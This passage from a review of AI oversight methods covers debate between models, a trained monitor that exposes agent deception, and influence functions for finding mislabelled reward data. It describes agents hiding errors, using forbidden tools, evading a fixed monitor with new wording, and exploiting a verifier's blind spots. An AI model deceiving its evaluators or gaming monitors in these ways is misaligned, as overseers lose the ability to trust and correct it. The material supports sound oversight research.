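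Debate can also fail because of the obfuscated-argument problem, even with an attentive judge. A dishonest debater can give an argument so long that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge has time to check only one, an honest debater who has to guess which step is wrong will expose the error in one debate out of 1,000 on average. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol designed to reduce this problem, but their own debates, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, were too short to test it.

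Carro and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which training debaters against a weaker judge model improved the judge's accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learnt to exploit its weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce reward labels, cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

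### A monitor that learns to find deception

A judge could get help from a critic whose only job is to find deception. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, treat this as a game between an agent and a monitor. The evaluator still sees only part of what happened and gives a reward R_obs for it. The monitor reads the complete record and writes a critique, which a fixed verifier checks against that record. The verifier's score V is +c if the critique correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. Training teaches the monitor to maximise V and the agent to maximise

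R_obs − λV,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In equilibrium, the monitor gives the highest-scoring critique of every possible record, and the agent can't do better by changing its policy. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game. No equilibrium includes deception if the verifier is perfect, some honest policy achieves the highest true return, and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds the extra benefit that the policy gets from the evaluator's errors.

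In the earlier CUDA agent example, at 50 per cent suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 point better than logging them, and half the installations fail. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points per hidden failure makes hiding errors score worse than logging them. The theorem requires a penalty of more than 3 points because it also counts the half point of true return that hiding loses.

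This guarantee covers deceptive inflation but not overjustification. If an agent attempts an installation that is likely to fail just to show the labeller a logged failure, it is being wasteful but does not deceive the labeller, so the monitor would report nothing.

The guarantee still holds when the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average score for any critique is off by less than c/2 and the penalty remains large enough. A correct critique should score at least c points more than an incorrect one, so errors below c/2 can't reverse their order. To keep errors small, Li and colleagues require the monitor to quote its evidence. A program checks that the quotation appears in the record, and a language model then judges whether it supports the accusation.

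They tested the method on role-play, question answering and online shopping. In role-play, the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake that only it knew about. The other two tasks included forbidden tools that made success easier. These are the results for an agent with 8 billion parameters, where "honest success" means completing the task without those tools:

| Training | Deception in role-play | Honest success, questions | Honest success, shopping |
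|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Monitor that doesn't learn | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that learns | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| Smaller monitor that learns | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

Across three agents, honest success in shopping averaged 39.8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. Most of that lead came from the two smaller agents, as the agent in the table gained only 5.4 points. With a fixed monitor, deception often fell at first and then rose as the agent found wording that the monitor missed.

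Li and colleagues estimate the verifier's error at 0.176c, well below c/2, but that figure is twice the larger of its two average error rates, and the theorem limits the error on every possible critique. A verifier that is right 91 per cent of the time could still be wrong about every instance of one kind of deception, and the agent would then have reason to specialise in that kind. The monitor also needs a record it can understand. If the record shows only that the learner ran moulding program 7, the monitor may find nothing to quote.

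### Finding the labels that do harm

Trainers who already have a large set of labels can use a small trusted set to look for mistakes in it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how each label affects a reward model's performance on trusted cases. For a label d, the influence is

I(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d).

Here ℓ(d) is the model's loss on that label and L_val is its total loss on the trusted cases. ∇ means the direction in which a loss increases fastest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted cases. Suppose a model has a single parameter, ∇L_val is −0.5, H is 2 and ∇ℓ(d) is 0.4. The influence is +0.1, so the label is suspect.

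Min and colleagues tested this on 15,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. In one test they changed some labels to favour longer replies, and in another they changed some to favour flattery. They measured detection on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Influence scored 0.8 on the length bias and 0.711 on flattery, against about 0.6 for other statistical methods. They also looked for mistakes in the original human labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But 38 of the suspect labels were correct, so discarding everything the method flags would also remove good data.

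As few as 50 trusted cases were enough if they were relevant to the mistake. To detect the length bias, the researchers used trusted cases in which the better reply was short. When they took the trusted cases from a different dataset, the detection score fell to 0.62. So the trainers need some idea of which mistake they are looking for. For example, a trusted set of ordinary strawberries and scarves would give them little reason to suspect a label that calls plastic fruit real.

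The method could do harm if the same plastic strawberries fooled the experts who labelled the trusted set. The few labels that correctly reject plastic would disagree with the trusted cases, so the method would tend to flag them as mistakes.

The other remedies also depend on correct judgement. A simulated outcome helps only if the labeller can recognise it as bad, and pointing out a flaw helps a debater only if the judge accepts that it is one. The better-informed judgement must be right about some objects of each kind that fools the ordinary labeller, though not about every object. If the learner invents a new kind that also fools the experts, the debaters' judge and the verifier, none of these methods will produce a label that counts against it.
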